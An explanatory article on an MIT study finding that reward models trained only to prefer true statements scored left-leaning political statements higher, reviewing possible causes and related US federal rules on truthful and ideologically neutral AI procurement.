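Broad misalignment is a crude measure of values, since robbing banks is wrong on almost any view. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined whether training for truth also changes a model's response to contested opinions. It studied reward models, which score answers. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so whatever a reward model scores highly can affect how a chatbot answers.

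They first tested three public reward models that had learned from people's general preferences between answers. All three gave higher scores to left-leaning statements on average. People may prefer an answer for many reasons, including its politics, so the researchers then trained reward models of their own to prefer only true statements over false ones. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, a collection of questions meant to elicit popular misconceptions
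- FEVER, claims about people and things based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, school-style science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods from GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, such as that orangutans are great apes or that Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun

The researchers trained models of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) on each dataset and repeated each run five times. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one says employers should decide.

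The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was usually larger in larger models.

The researchers checked two simple explanations. One was that the truthfulness datasets contained political material. They found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. The other was that false statements and right-leaning statements were written in a similar style. If both contained "not" more often, for example, a model might give both lower scores. To test this, the researchers trained a program that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts, so style may explain that result, but there was no clear match on the other three datasets.

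The lean also varied by subject. Left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 points higher on labour unions and 0.12 higher on LGBTQ+ rights, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation. Each of these numbers combines the overall effect with the figure for that topic. It is hard to see how facts about subjects such as orangutans would support both labour unions and the death penalty.

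A lean in either direction on unions or taxes doesn't make a model's values better or worse, because both are contested questions. The result also doesn't prove that truth supports left-wing values, since that wouldn't explain the result on the death penalty. Nor can it be cited as proof that the datasets were biased unless someone identifies the bias.

### Where the lean might come from

Some of the political statements contain factual claims, which may account for part of the lean. One pair sets the claim that clean energy creates jobs against the claim that subsidies for it waste money. A model trained to recognise true statements could favour one of these because it looks more factually plausible, without preferring the values of that side. Repeating the test with only pairs that are mainly about what the law should require, like the one about family leave, would reduce this problem.

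The lean may also have existed before training on true or false answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training sets of several open models. Across eight policy issues, the positions common in the text correlated strongly (0.88) with those the models expressed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also points to pretraining.

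This explanation fits the stronger lean in larger models, which may learn more of the associations in their training text. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The researchers also point out that checking data can catch invented facts but not political bias.

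Pretraining is not a complete explanation, though. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models tended to lean further right before fine-tuning than after it. If that is correct, something in fine-tuning also contributes.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless involves moral assumptions that tend to go with left-leaning principles. This could explain the lean in the three public reward models. This explanation is less convincing for the models that learned only to prefer facts to falsehoods, since nobody trained those to be harmless.

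The study also has no measurement from before the truthfulness training, because an ordinary pretrained model doesn't score statements. It therefore can't show that learning to prefer the truth moved any model to the left. Fulay and colleagues could investigate this by training similar reward models on a preference unrelated to truth, such as for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. If those models also favoured left-leaning statements, the truthfulness training would be an unlikely cause.

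The size of any political lean is also uncertain. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews later research that confirmed a leftward tendency but found that earlier tests had overstated it and that small changes in a question's format could substantially alter the result.

### Truth and neutrality in US policy

The US government treats truthfulness and political neutrality as separate requirements when it buys language models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, requires federal agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's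 output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order connects the two in its opening section, where it argues that ideological agendas make models less accurate. Its main target is diversity, equity and inclusion, and one of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. This is a claim about how values affect accuracy, and even if it is right, an accurate model could still have a political lean.

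In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order, noting that truth-seeking would probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) repeated both principles in a letter about buying AI.

Vought's guidance also lets agencies ask a vendor for evidence such as accuracy scores and results from matched political prompts. A model that a vendor fine-tuned only on science facts might come to favour one party's positions, as the MIT reward models did. The vendor might not have broken the neutrality rule, which concerns judgments that developers build in intentionally. But the matched prompts could reveal the lean, which a science test would probably miss.
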